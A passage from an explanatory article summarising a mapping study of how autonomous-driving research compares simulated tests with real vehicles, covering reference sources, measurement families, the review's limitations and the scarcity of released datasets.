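| Estimating the car's position | 130 | real vehicle | 56 (43%) |
| Steering, braking and vehicle motion | 136 | real vehicle | 58 (43%) |
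| Onboard computer and driving software | 143 | real vehicle | 61 (43%) |

Perception studies therefore most often use a dataset such as KITTI to represent reality. Recordings are suitable for comparing images or detections, but on their own they support only open-loop tests. For each part of the test, roughly a fifth of the studies used a simulator as a reference, and a similar share had no reference. The counts are approximate for each part, because the reviewers recorded sources for a whole study, and a source may have supported only some of the study's comparisons.

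Lambertenghi and colleagues grouped the measurements into four families: sensor data and perception, driving behaviour, vehicle dynamics, and safety outcomes. Sensor data and perception measurements appear in 107 studies, but safety outcomes appear in only 34. Only 61 studies (26%) use more than one family, and three use all four. Researchers cannot tell from images alone whether a rendering error makes the car brake late, and they may not be able to tell from collision counts alone which error caused the collisions. Using several families establishes the link between error and outcome only if researchers change one property of the simulation at a time and follow its effect through to the test verdict.

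The reviewers concluded, much as the engineers did, that the importance of a gap depends on how a developer will use the result. The two conclusions are not entirely independent, because Johannes Betz of the Technical University of Munich co-wrote both studies.

A mapping study counts the published studies that use each method but does not measure how well the methods work. If 14 studies use diffusion models and six use neural rendering, it does not follow that diffusion models produce more reliable tests. The search also left out company reports and papers without peer review, which include much of the recent work on generated video. Failed attempts are less likely to be published at all. Three reviewers divided most of the screening, so some decisions were not checked by a second person.

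Lambertenghi and colleagues call for shared collections of paired simulated and physical tests, with complete counts of the cases where the two verdicts agree and disagree. Very few studies could contribute to such a collection as they stand. Only seven of the 235 studies released a dataset, and 188 reported no public code, data or other material for repeating the comparison.
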